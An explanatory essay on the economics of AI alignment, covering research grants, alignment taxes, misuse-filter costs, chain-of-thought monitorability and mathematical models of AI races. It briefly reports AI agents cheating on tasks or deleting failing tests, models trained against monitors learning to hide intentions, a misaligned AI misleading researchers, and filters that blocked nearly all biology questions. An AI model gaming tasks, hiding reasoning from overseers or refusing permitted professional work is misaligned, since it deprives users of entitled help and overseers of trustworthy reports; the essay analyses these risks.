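The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round of grants. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries sought funding, and the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. One grant went to LawZero. Another went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who want to apply their research on how rules and incentives shape behaviour to AI systems. A third went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training method whose outcomes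 follow a known probability distribution. If it works at a useful scale, developers could better predict what kind of system a training run will produce.

These projects are sensible to try, but very small. The average grant is £450,000, or about $600,000, which pays for one researcher for a little over 14 months at $500,000 a year. All 60 grants together pay for about 72 years of one researcher's work. The real figure is probably higher, because academics often cost less than $500,000 a year and the institute also offers cloud computing and help from its own staff.

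It's too soon to judge the results, since the first grants date from February. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open a second round in the summer, but its programme page, *The Alignment Project*, now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The field will have trouble attracting mathematicians and economists if it invites 800 applications and then accepts no more for a year.

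Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said at the launch that progress on alignment is "not happening fast enough" compared with AI development, Transformer reported. More money might or might not speed up that progress. The British government gave a more commercial reason for the programme, saying that solving alignment would remove one of the largest obstacles to AI adoption.

### What machine-checked proofs can and can't do

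The best evidence that a small effort can achieve a lot comes from a company, Anthropic. In October 2026 it and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's post *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. In some cases Claude first found and fixed bugs that would have made the proof impossible.

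The comparison makes the new work look slightly better than it is, because some of its proofs are narrow. One shows that certain test programs, built from a library for a type of chip called RISC-V, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Even so, a company can now produce hundreds of proofs of a kind that only a few expert teams could once afford. If alignment research were like this, the first premise would be strongly supported.

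A proof needs an exact statement of what should be true, such as "This program never reads memory that doesn't belong to it." The program's text determines what it will do, so a mathematician or an AI can reason about every possible input, including those nobody has tried.

The code that runs a frontier model is quite short and mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Engineers could prove that it multiplies them correctly and still know nothing about how the model behaves, because the behaviour depends on what the numbers are. Training sets those numbers, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code.

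The larger obstacle is that nobody has managed to express "does what its developers intend" as a formula. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to keep customers happy and turns this into a rule that the number of complaints must fall. An agent that deletes the complaints follows the rule but is misaligned, so a valid proof that an agent will always follow the rule would not show that it is aligned.

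Proofs about software help with safety indirectly, by reducing bugs. An AI agent trying to escape the computer it runs on, or a thief trying to copy a model, often has to exploit a bug, so having fewer of them makes both harder. This limits the damage a misaligned system can do, but doesn't make the system any less misaligned.

### Is safety keeping pace?

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder for people to oversee. Safety researchers therefore have to explain and control systems that are changing as they work.

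The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of AI agents in the same month, and its best results are more encouraging. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives agents tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The two agents that cheated most were Grok 4.7, in 50.9% of runs, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

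OpenAI's best model is also one of the most capable in the world, so a highly capable model need not cheat often. At least one developer already knows how to get the cheating rate below 1% in these tests. The gap between Google's two models suggests that a company's progress on one system doesn't automatically carry over to all the others it sells, though the gap may just reflect that Flash is older and smaller.

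However, a cheating rate of 0.8% does not mean that an agent is nearly aligned. If a company gave such an agent 10,000 similar tasks a day, it would cheat on about 80 of them. A low test score also doesn't show what a system would do if it were capable enough to get away with something much worse. An agent that cheats on a coding task usually leaves evidence, and the researchers who designed the task know where to look for it, but misalignment risk comes mostly from cases where researchers don't know where to look.

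### What money can't hurry

Some safety research speeds up almost in proportion to the number of people doing it. If 60 teams look for a new idea independently and each has the same chance of finding it in any given year, 120 teams will on average find it in half the time. This only works if the teams try different things, because teams with the same assumptions may all miss the same answer. That is a reason to favor the Alignment Project's mix of mathematicians, economists and physicists. Searching for flaws in existing models, building tests and checking other people's results are also easy to divide among many people.

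Other research has to be done in sequence. A team can't refine a training method until somebody has shown that the basic version works, and adding people doesn't shorten an experiment that takes four months to run. The most awkward delay is that researchers can't test whether a technique works on a much more capable system until one exists, and by then the system may already be dangerous.

The research takes *s* + *p*/*n* years in total, where *s* is the years of work that must happen in sequence, *p* is the years today's researchers would need for the work they could divide up, and *n* is the factor by which the workforce grows. If *s* is two years and *p* is eight, today's field needs ten years. Ten times as many people would cut this to 2.8 years, but another tenfold increase would save only about nine months more. No budget could bring the total below two years in this example, and the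 front-runner's lead is only about seven months.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *s*. If it is three months, the optimists are right that the field just needs money, but if it is ten years, the field needs either a long pause or a great deal of luck. Dickens leans towards the second view. He argues that much current safety work would be most useful if AI capable of transforming society were more than 15 years away, while forecasts give a 25% to 75% chance that it will arrive within five to ten years.

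Gan (2026) gives a more detailed model, with a more hopeful answer, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. An AI company divides its computing power among making AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe without taking too much service away from customers or delaying any new capability beyond a deadline. It can shift computing power from customer service to safety research without changing when new capabilities arrive. It can also shift computing power from capability research, which delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each one, but the world then also spends longer at each dangerous stage.

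In the version where full speed brings a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers early on cuts the chance to 51%. In the version where full speed brings a 25% chance, the same policy cuts it to 14%. Of the policies Gan tested that also slow capability research, the best lowers the chance by only about one more percentage point.

This supports the view that resources matter more than time, but less than it first appears to. The deadline rules out long delays, so the model can't show what a ten-year halt would achieve. The regulator also has to make the company serve its customers less, which a company with a rival close behind would resist. And a 51% chance of catastrophe is a terrible result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to want both more time and more resources. By Gan's account, he has argued for slowing development and using the extra time for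 safety research.

AI systems that do research could change the calculation, because *n* can count copies of an AI as well as people. A company can run thousands of copies of a good AI researcher, and the 123 software libraries are an example of the result. AI could also shorten some of the sequential work, because it can plan the next experiment within minutes of seeing the last result. For these reasons, Karnofsky hoped that a lead of a few months might be enough.

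Two things limit that hope, and the first is the difficulty of checking the work. Claude's proofs are useful because a simple program can confirm that every step is correct, so nobody has to trust Claude. But no program can confirm that a new alignment method will work on a superintelligence. People would have to judge the argument themselves, and if the AI that wrote it were misaligned, it might have reasons to mislead them. AI lowers the cost of work most when the work is easy to check, and alignment research includes less work of that kind than software development does.

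The AI systems that speed up safety research also speed up research that makes AI more capable. If both go ten times faster, safety falls no further behind, but people have less time to respond. Governments still need months to pass a law, and a company's directors still need a few days to read a report. AI systems help safety catch up with capability only if companies assign a larger share of them to safety than they do of their human researchers.

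### Calls for a Manhattan Project

Some supporters of the technical approach think modest programmes are far too small. They want an effort like the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

The fullest plan is *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. It would force the leading American developers to share their plans in confidence and work together on safety. They could train the riskiest models only in secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks. Outside scientists would get access to large models to study what happens inside them. The original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, and the essay suggests that several billion would be enough to build models well ahead of anything a company could profitably train at the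 time.

The last part is worrying because the government would deliberately build systems that might be dangerous, to study them before anyone else had them. The essay accepts that this could go badly, but argues that if alignment turns out to be extremely hard, the project would give governments solid evidence for shutting everything down. Fox makes almost the same point about his fund, but here it holds only if any failure stays inside the laboratory.

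In the Las Vegas Review-Journal article *How Trump can make AI safe*, the entrepreneur Judd Rosenblatt calls for much more funding for unusual approaches to alignment that the main laboratories neglect. He also suggests that President Trump use his talent for deals to secure a framework for responsible AI development, so he doesn't treat research as a complete substitute for diplomacy.

Spending such sums would be worthwhile if it worked. The economist Charles Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic (reported in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to slow a disease that killed around 0.3% of the people it infected. On that basis, even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone would justify a very large effort. Four percent of US GDP today is more than $1 trillion, several hundred times what philanthropists will spend on AI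 safety this year.

In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee similarly compares spending on AI safety with spending on defence. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its armed forces, 8,000 times Lee's figure of $100 million for AI safety. Lee says this makes sense only if AI is 8,000 times less dangerous than a military threat. The safety figure is badly out of date, but even at $1.8 billion the ratio would be more than 400.

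People who replied to Lee quickly pointed out a flaw in the argument. The value of more funding depends on how much risk the next dollar removes, so a huge problem that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a small one with a known remedy. When one of them asked what Lee would spend the money on, Lee suggested grants to researchers, better security at AI companies and a reserve fund to help people through a sudden shutdown, but admitted that someone else could probably come up with a better plan. Lee also made the stronger point that people have often had to work on a problem before they could imagine the solution, as with the first biologists, who had no idea what modern medicine would look like.

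That is a good reason to fund research at a scale where many people can try many different things, but a weaker reason to start with $24 billion. The physicists of the Manhattan Project knew from theory that a bomb was possible and roughly how much uranium it would take, and they needed factories to make the material. Alignment researchers don't have such a theory. Until they do, the best use of a very large budget may be to pay for computing power and thousands of separate attempts, and much of the money will go to ideas that fail.

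A programme on this scale would also be hard to keep separate from the race. Rosenblatt says that solving alignment first would give America lasting technological dominance, and the Foundation for American Innovation wants the government to train the most powerful models in the world. A Chinese official who had read either article and saw the data centres in satellite images would have little reason to believe they were for safety.

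## What it costs a developer to use safe methods

The second premise of the technical case is that developers will use a safe method without being forced to, because the alignment tax will be low. According to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, the term first appeared in an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano describes two ways to deal with the tax. Researchers can reduce it by making AI systems easier to align or by speeding up work on kinds that are already easy to align. Companies and governments can also accept the tax, and coordination helps because each is more willing to accept it if the others do.

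On this view, research lowers the tax and coordination gets developers to accept whatever remains, so how much cooperation the world needs depends on how much tax is left. The LessWrong page *alignment tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where aligning a system makes it useless. At that maximum, developers can have only an unaligned AI or none, and research can't help. Two people could agree about everything else, including how dangerous AI is, and still disagree about a treaty because one expects a tax of 1% and the other expects 200%.

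### When a developer will pay

A developer that considers only its own interests uses the safe method if

*C* < (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₛ) × *h*,

where *C* is what the method costs the developer, *p*ᵤ is the chance of an accident without it, *p*ₛ is the chance with it, and *h* is the harm from an accident that the developer itself would bear. For society as a whole, the right figure is *H*, the harm to everyone. *H* is usually much larger than *h*, so some methods are worth using for society but not for the developer.

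Suppose a safe method reduces the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. An accident would cost the company $4 billion and the world $100 billion. The method costs the company $200 million, of which $40 million is for testing and computing and $160 million is profit lost to rivals that don't use it. The company's expected gain is 2% of $4 billion, or $80 million, which is less than the method costs, so the company doesn't use it. The world's expected gain would be 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion. Three changes would each reverse the company's decision.

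| Situation | Cost to the company | Company's gain from lower risk | Does it use the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $200 million | $80 million | No |
| Research lowers the tax | $60 million | $80 million | Yes |
| Courts make it pay for $8 billion more of the harm | $200 million | $240 million | Yes |
| A shared rule binds its rivals too | $40 million | $80 million | Yes, if somebody checks |

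The shared rule works because it removes the $160 million that the company would otherwise lose to less careful rivals. The company would support such a rule but would still be tempted to break it, since it could then win customers from the rivals that obeyed, so the arrangement in the last row requires somebody to check that companies comply.

Legal liability is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns. It would also be useless after a disaster that left no courts, and it is hard to enforce against a developer in a rival state. A national rule has a similar gap because it binds only domestic developers. If $100 million of the lost profit goes to foreign competitors, the company still faces a cost of $140 million under such a rule and has a good reason to lobby against it.

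The developer also relies on its own estimate of the danger. The people who run AI companies would also die in an extinction, so they have a strong reason to pay for safe methods if they believe the risk is real. But a company that thinks the method lowers the risk by only 0.1 points would value it at $4 million in this example. The companies least worried about accidents are therefore the least likely to take precautions, whether or not they are right.

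### Money, performance and delay

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, described three forms the tax can take in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A development tax is money spent on researchers, computing and human feedback. A performance tax makes the finished system worse at something customers want. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a capable model and having an aligned one.

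Performance taxes are easier to compare when measured in extra computing. If an aligned model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match an unaligned one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but it should be 30%, because the unaligned model also needs one attempt at each task.

He thinks even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to another company's model. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely used. He acknowledges that the products differed in other ways. A monopolist would also dislike the tax, because a worse product is worth less to customers and every day of delay means lost sales.

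### What misuse filters cost

The clearest measurements of the overhead that safe methods add come from filters that stop people from using AI to do harm, for instance by asking for help with a biological weapon. These filters address misuse, not misalignment, but their development shows how quickly engineers can reduce the overhead once they try.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the first version of Anthropic's filters, separate AI systems that check what the user asks and what the model answers. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes this increase as not statistically significant.

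A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a design that needs much less computing. As a model writes an answer, it produces a large set of intermediate numbers, which a simple program can use to check whether the exchange looks harmful. This adds almost no computing because the model has already produced the numbers. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, go to a larger filter that examines both sides of the conversation. In a one-month trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing, measured on traffic to a different model, Claude Opus 4.

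The new filters were also harder to defeat, even though the extra computing they required fell by more than 95%. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers didn't find any one method that got detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions. The fall in refusals is less impressive than it looks, because the 0.38-point increase could have been chance, and when Cunningham and colleagues measured an older-style system themselves, it refused only 0.073% of real queries.

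The performance tax can rise again when models become more dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards on all topics together triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists lost almost all of the new model's benefit for biology questions.

The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the filters improved, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An update in August cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%, though the filters still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying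 that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. That is one person's account, but Leike predicted this reaction.

### Does safety training make models worse at reasoning?

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" on such a model by comparing its reasoning performance before and after safety training. If *J*(θ₀) is its score before and *J*(θ) its score after, the tax is *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ), or zero if the score didn't fall. A model that solved 80 of 100 problems before safety training and 76 afterwards would have paid a tax of four points. (These scores are invented.)

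*Safety Tax* (2025) tested the usual order of training, in which developers first teach a model to reason and then make it safe. Reasoning training made the model better at reasoning but less safe. Safety training then restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the experiment used two safety training datasets, and the one that improved safety more also reduced general ability more.

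Researchers have several ideas for reducing this loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that freezes the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning and gives the rest safety training. Another method uses safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult examples and rewards results that a program can check. The 2025 survey found that earlier methods had reduced the loss, but a slight one remained.

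Part of this tax may come from the order of training, since a later stage can disturb what a model learned in an earlier one. If so, better training methods could remove much of it. The tax would be more worrying if it came from safety itself, for example because considering the consequences of each action will always slow a model down.

### The price of readable reasoning

Written reasoning also lets people, or another AI, check whether a model is planning to cheat. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that a little training against cheating that a monitor spots made agents more capable and better aligned, but too much taught them to hide their intentions and keep cheating. To prevent models from learning to hide their intentions, a developer may have to give up some of the improvement this training would bring, a loss the paper calls a "monitorability tax".

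*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between how capable a model is and how easy it is to monitor. One small model trained to follow instructions became highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, had more success with an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it helped with all of them. The extra stage takes money and time, but it may be worthwhile if the model keeps its abilities.

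A developer may lose more from the systems it would have to avoid building. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes make a model better at reasoning without writing anything down. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

OpenAI has already released one such model, Astra. In its own report, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change. OpenAI did report it, but reporting a loss is much easier than preventing it. The tax here is the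 difference between Astra and the best model OpenAI could have built with fully readable reasoning. No outsider can measure that difference, because the second model doesn't exist.

### When safety pays for itself

Alignment sometimes improves a product, which makes the performance tax negative. In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was much better at following instructions. People on average preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike roughly guesses that the work cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, so there was still a development tax.

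The same incentive applies to AI agents. A company that pays for an agent to fix its software doesn't want one that deletes the failing tests. Gray Swan's results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that a developer needn't give up capability to prevent such cheating.

Customers pay only for the alignment they can see. They notice when an accounting agent gets the totals wrong, but they can't tell whether it would behave differently if it controlled the company's servers and no one was watching. They may not pay 10% more for an agent that wouldn't. Commercial pressure therefore gives developers more reason to improve ordinary reliability than to prevent the rare, severe failures behind most misalignment risk.

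### The argument that known plans have low taxes

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, stated the second premise explicitly in a 2023 forum essay, *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*. He argued that good enough plans might make coordination unnecessary because most developers would adopt them voluntarily.

He had two main plans in mind. The first is for agents built around a language model, which plan by writing instructions to themselves. The developer states the agent's goals in ordinary language and builds the agent to refer back to them whenever it plans. Separate reviews, some by fresh copies of the model, check the plans before the agent acts. The second, from the researcher Steve Byrnes, is for systems that learn from rewards. The developer gets the system to think about human flourishing, pauses it, and strengthens the connections between whatever is active at that moment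 and the part of the system that assigns value. The system should then value human flourishing as it understands it.

Herd expects both plans to be cheap because they need little extra engineering or computing and apply to the kinds of AI that companies are likely to build anyway, so developers don't have to start again with an unfamiliar design. Both plans also use what the system has already learned about people, so programmers don't have to define a good goal from scratch.

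The argument is more plausible for language-model agents now than in 2023, since companies build them and give them goals in plain language. But a reviewer that uses a tenth as much computing as the agent would still impose a 10% tax, the level Leike thinks could be prohibitive. A developer could reduce this tax by reviewing only risky actions, much as Anthropic's first filter, which uses little computing, sends only suspicious exchanges to a second filter that uses more.

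Herd makes a good argument that the tax is low, but the plans might not work. He says they might produce only a loose alignment at first, which may not last once a system can keep learning and change itself. A language model may also slip into playing a hostile character, or write down reasoning that doesn't reflect what it is doing. Even if the plans are as promising as he thinks, he puts the chance of disaster at around 50%, which is little reassurance for anyone who wants to rely on them alone. He also worries that promising but untested plans give companies an excuse to go at full speed.

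### Why today's taxes may not last

Researchers can measure the tax only for methods that already exist, on models that people can still test. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so nobody can measure the tax on doing it. Leike warned that present techniques will stop working at some point, because they rely on people to judge a model's answers, and people will struggle to do that when the questions are too hard for them.

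How much a developer gives up by using a safe method can change. When capable models did most of their thinking in text, for example, a developer could monitor them without giving up much. If the best models reason silently, a developer that insists on readable text must accept a weaker model. Herd's plan for language-model agents would then have the same drawback, since it depends on agents planning in words that someone can review.

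The cost could also fall. Anthropic's filters became more than 20 times cheaper in about a year, and a highly capable AI might find alignment methods that no human researcher would think of. The measurements therefore don't support a confident forecast of whether the cost will rise or fall, but they do support the second premise for current models and for failures that customers or testers can detect.

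### Which tax matters most in a race

For a developer in a race, delay is the most serious drawback of safe methods. A foundation or government can reimburse a developer for $40 million spent on testing, but it can't give back six months spent on safety while a rival caught up. This is a problem for the view that modest funding is enough, because a subsidy removes only the financial burden, which well-funded developers could most easily bear themselves.

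A performance tax can also be a delay in disguise. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a developer whose safe model needs a fraction *t* more computing is behind by

ln(1 + *t*) / ln(*g*) years.

If *g* is 4, the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first filters would delay a developer by a little under two months, and the 1% overhead of the newer ones by less than three days. An overhead of 100% would cause a six-month delay, using up nearly all of a seven-month lead. The value of *g* is an assumption, and the formula works only if extra computing can make up for the lost performance, which it could not do for a filter that blocks every biology question.

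Performance matters much less when a developer uses an AI only for its own safety research. Leike imagines this research needing computing worth 1% of the cost of developing the next model. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a wealthy company could afford. The company could therefore study alignment with a very slow but well-aligned system while selling a faster one. However, the taxes compound if each new generation of models is harder to align than the last.

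Even then, the developer needs time to do the research. It took OpenAI about nine months to get from GPT-3 to an aligned version. Leike says the company could later do the same job in about three months, because it could reuse its data and code. A developer with a seven-month lead could finish the three-month job before losing its lead, but not the nine-month one. But Leike doesn't expect the same speedup for models that need new techniques. If alignment falls behind, he thinks developers would have to slow down or pause, which he calls "a very difficult coordination problem".

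## How models of a race explain lost safety

Economists and political scientists use mathematical models to study how much safety a developer in a race will give up, and what would persuade it to give up less. Nobody has measured most of the numbers these models need, so the models can't forecast the danger from AI. They are more useful for comparing remedies, especially for examining whether cheaper safety can replace better relations between rivals.

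### The basic model

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

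Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For the United States and China, enmity would depend on how each government expects the other to behave if it gets superintelligence first.

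Every team in this model knows exactly how likely a disaster is and considers it the worst possible outcome. The teams take risks anyway, because each would rather accept some chance of disaster than let a rival win.

### How a small lead costs safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If both choose full safety, the leader wins and nothing goes wrong. But the laggard could win by giving up slightly more than Δ of safety. Its payoff would then be about 1 − Δ, compared with 1 − *e* if the leader wins, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If Δ is smaller than *e*, the laggard cuts safety, and the leader has to do the same to stay ahead.

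This continues until the laggard has nothing to gain from overtaking. If the leader's safety is *s*, the laggard has to go just below *s* − Δ to finish first, which gives it a chance of success of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = Δ/*e*,

with a maximum of 1. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give for the leader.

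With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard could overtake only by lowering its own chance of success to 20%, which would give it an expected value of 0.2. Conceding gives it a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which has the same expected value. Halving the enmity or doubling the gap would raise the leader's safety to 0.8 and reduce the chance of disaster to 20%.

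The leader finishes first in all these cases, so giving up safety only makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster.

### Cheaper safety or less enmity

In the original model, one unit of safety always costs one unit of speed. If it costs *t* units instead, the laggard has to give up Δ/*t* of safety to overtake, and the same reasoning gives

*s* = Δ / (*t* × *e*),

again with a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues do not include this formula, but it is equivalent to changing how much capability matters in their model compared with risk-taking. They thought people could do little about that balance, except steer research towards kinds of AI where skipping precautions gains little.

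Reducing the time that safety precautions take helps because it makes skipping them less useful. If precautions hardly slow anyone down, a developer that is behind will hardly catch up by dropping all of them.

In this model, research that reduces how much teams must sacrifice for safety (*t*) can substitute for cooperation that lowers enmity (*e*). Halving *t* has exactly the same effect as halving *e*, and a large enough reduction in either gets the leader to full safety without the other. Until then, reducing one makes reducing the other more effective. For example, cutting *t* by 10% adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of success when enmity is 0.5, and about 9 when it is 0.25.

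The formula is easier to apply to AI if speed is in months, so that Δ is the lead time and *t* is the delay from using a completely safe method. With a seven-month lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses full safety as long as the delay is no more than 14 months, twice its lead. It can do this because the laggard would have to skip about half the safety work to overtake, and would rather lose than take that risk. People who compare the lead directly with the delay implicitly assume that enmity is 1.

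If the safe version takes 24 extra months, as Yudkowsky feared, the leader's safety falls to 0.58 and the chance of disaster is 42%. Restoring full safety would require researchers to cut the delay to 14 months or diplomats to cut enmity to about 0.29. These figures assume that every month of safety work removes the same amount of risk, which is unlikely.

The formula doesn't apply if nobody knows a safe method. Suppose the best available precautions have only a 30% chance of success. The chance of disaster is then at least 70%, no matter how large the lead is or how friendly the teams are, because in this model somebody always builds the AI. Real rivals who trusted each other could wait until they had a better method. So an agreement that gains time is a different remedy from reducing enmity, and discovering a safe method is different from making a known one easier to use.

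### More teams and more information

With more than two teams, the runner-up is usually closer to the leader, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

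| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own position can't tell whether cutting corners would help. If it knows only its own capability, it takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader takes large risks whenever another team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

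However, if capability varies little and enmity is low, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each team to know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger slightly if capability varies a lot and each team knows only its own, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

The result about information complicates the case for a verified treaty, because inspectors would tell each side how close the other is. If the treaty then collapsed, both might race harder than if they had never known.

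### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) adds the option to wait, which the basic model lacks. In their model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, deploying it carries no risk.

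In one example, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state deploys anything at first. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would take a risk that neither would have taken before. Further safety improvements would eventually lower the overall risk.

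This is risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. The sudden change in behaviour comes partly from the small number of options in the model, and a real government would probably respond more gradually. But the incentive is plausible for AI. A company that would not release a system with a 20% chance of disaster might release one with a 5% chance.

Safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies, since they would deploy the dangerous version anyway. In this model, making the technology safer sometimes increases the risk, but reducing enmity never does. That is a reason to prefer cooperation, at least where rivals are now holding back because they fear the technology.

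Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the basic model by arguing that a larger lead is not always safer. If enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology, it may gamble before it falls further behind. It might be more cautious if it caught up, because it could then get the same performance more safely. A laggard with no realistic chance of winning tends to give up. Export controls that widen the American lead could therefore lead China to gamble or to give up, depending on how capable it remains.

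*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a smaller version of risk compensation in a model of three companies racing through the period when AI is taking over AI research. If safety research were 25% more productive and the companies kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would respond by putting 61% of their computing power into making AI more capable, up from 50%, and the chance would fall only to 66%. With larger improvements in productivity, this response would cancel up to about a third of the reduction in risk, so safety research still helps in this model.

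### Can rivals slow down without a treaty?

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one of three companies destroys them all, but each hopes to win a commercial prize by reaching advanced AI early. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that outperforms human experts in every scientific field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a single rule set the pace for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

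The 18 months and the 75% come from a published scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the prize so that the companies race at that speed. Gan therefore assumes the race that the model is meant to explain. If the danger at full speed is assumed to be 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, so the benefit is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

In this model, one company can do little alone. If only one of the three adopts the slow pace, the other two slow down a little and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Devoting more computing power to safety also has a limited effect. If all three companies raised the share from 5% to 25%, they would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%.

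Companies might race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this happens when the market is above a critical size. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and spreading the same resources across more firms increases the share that goes to speed.

These results suggest that somebody has to impose a limit. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. They model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research raises the level of capability that people can handle at a steady pace. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below that level, but once it goes above, a disaster could strike at any moment and end both firms' profits.

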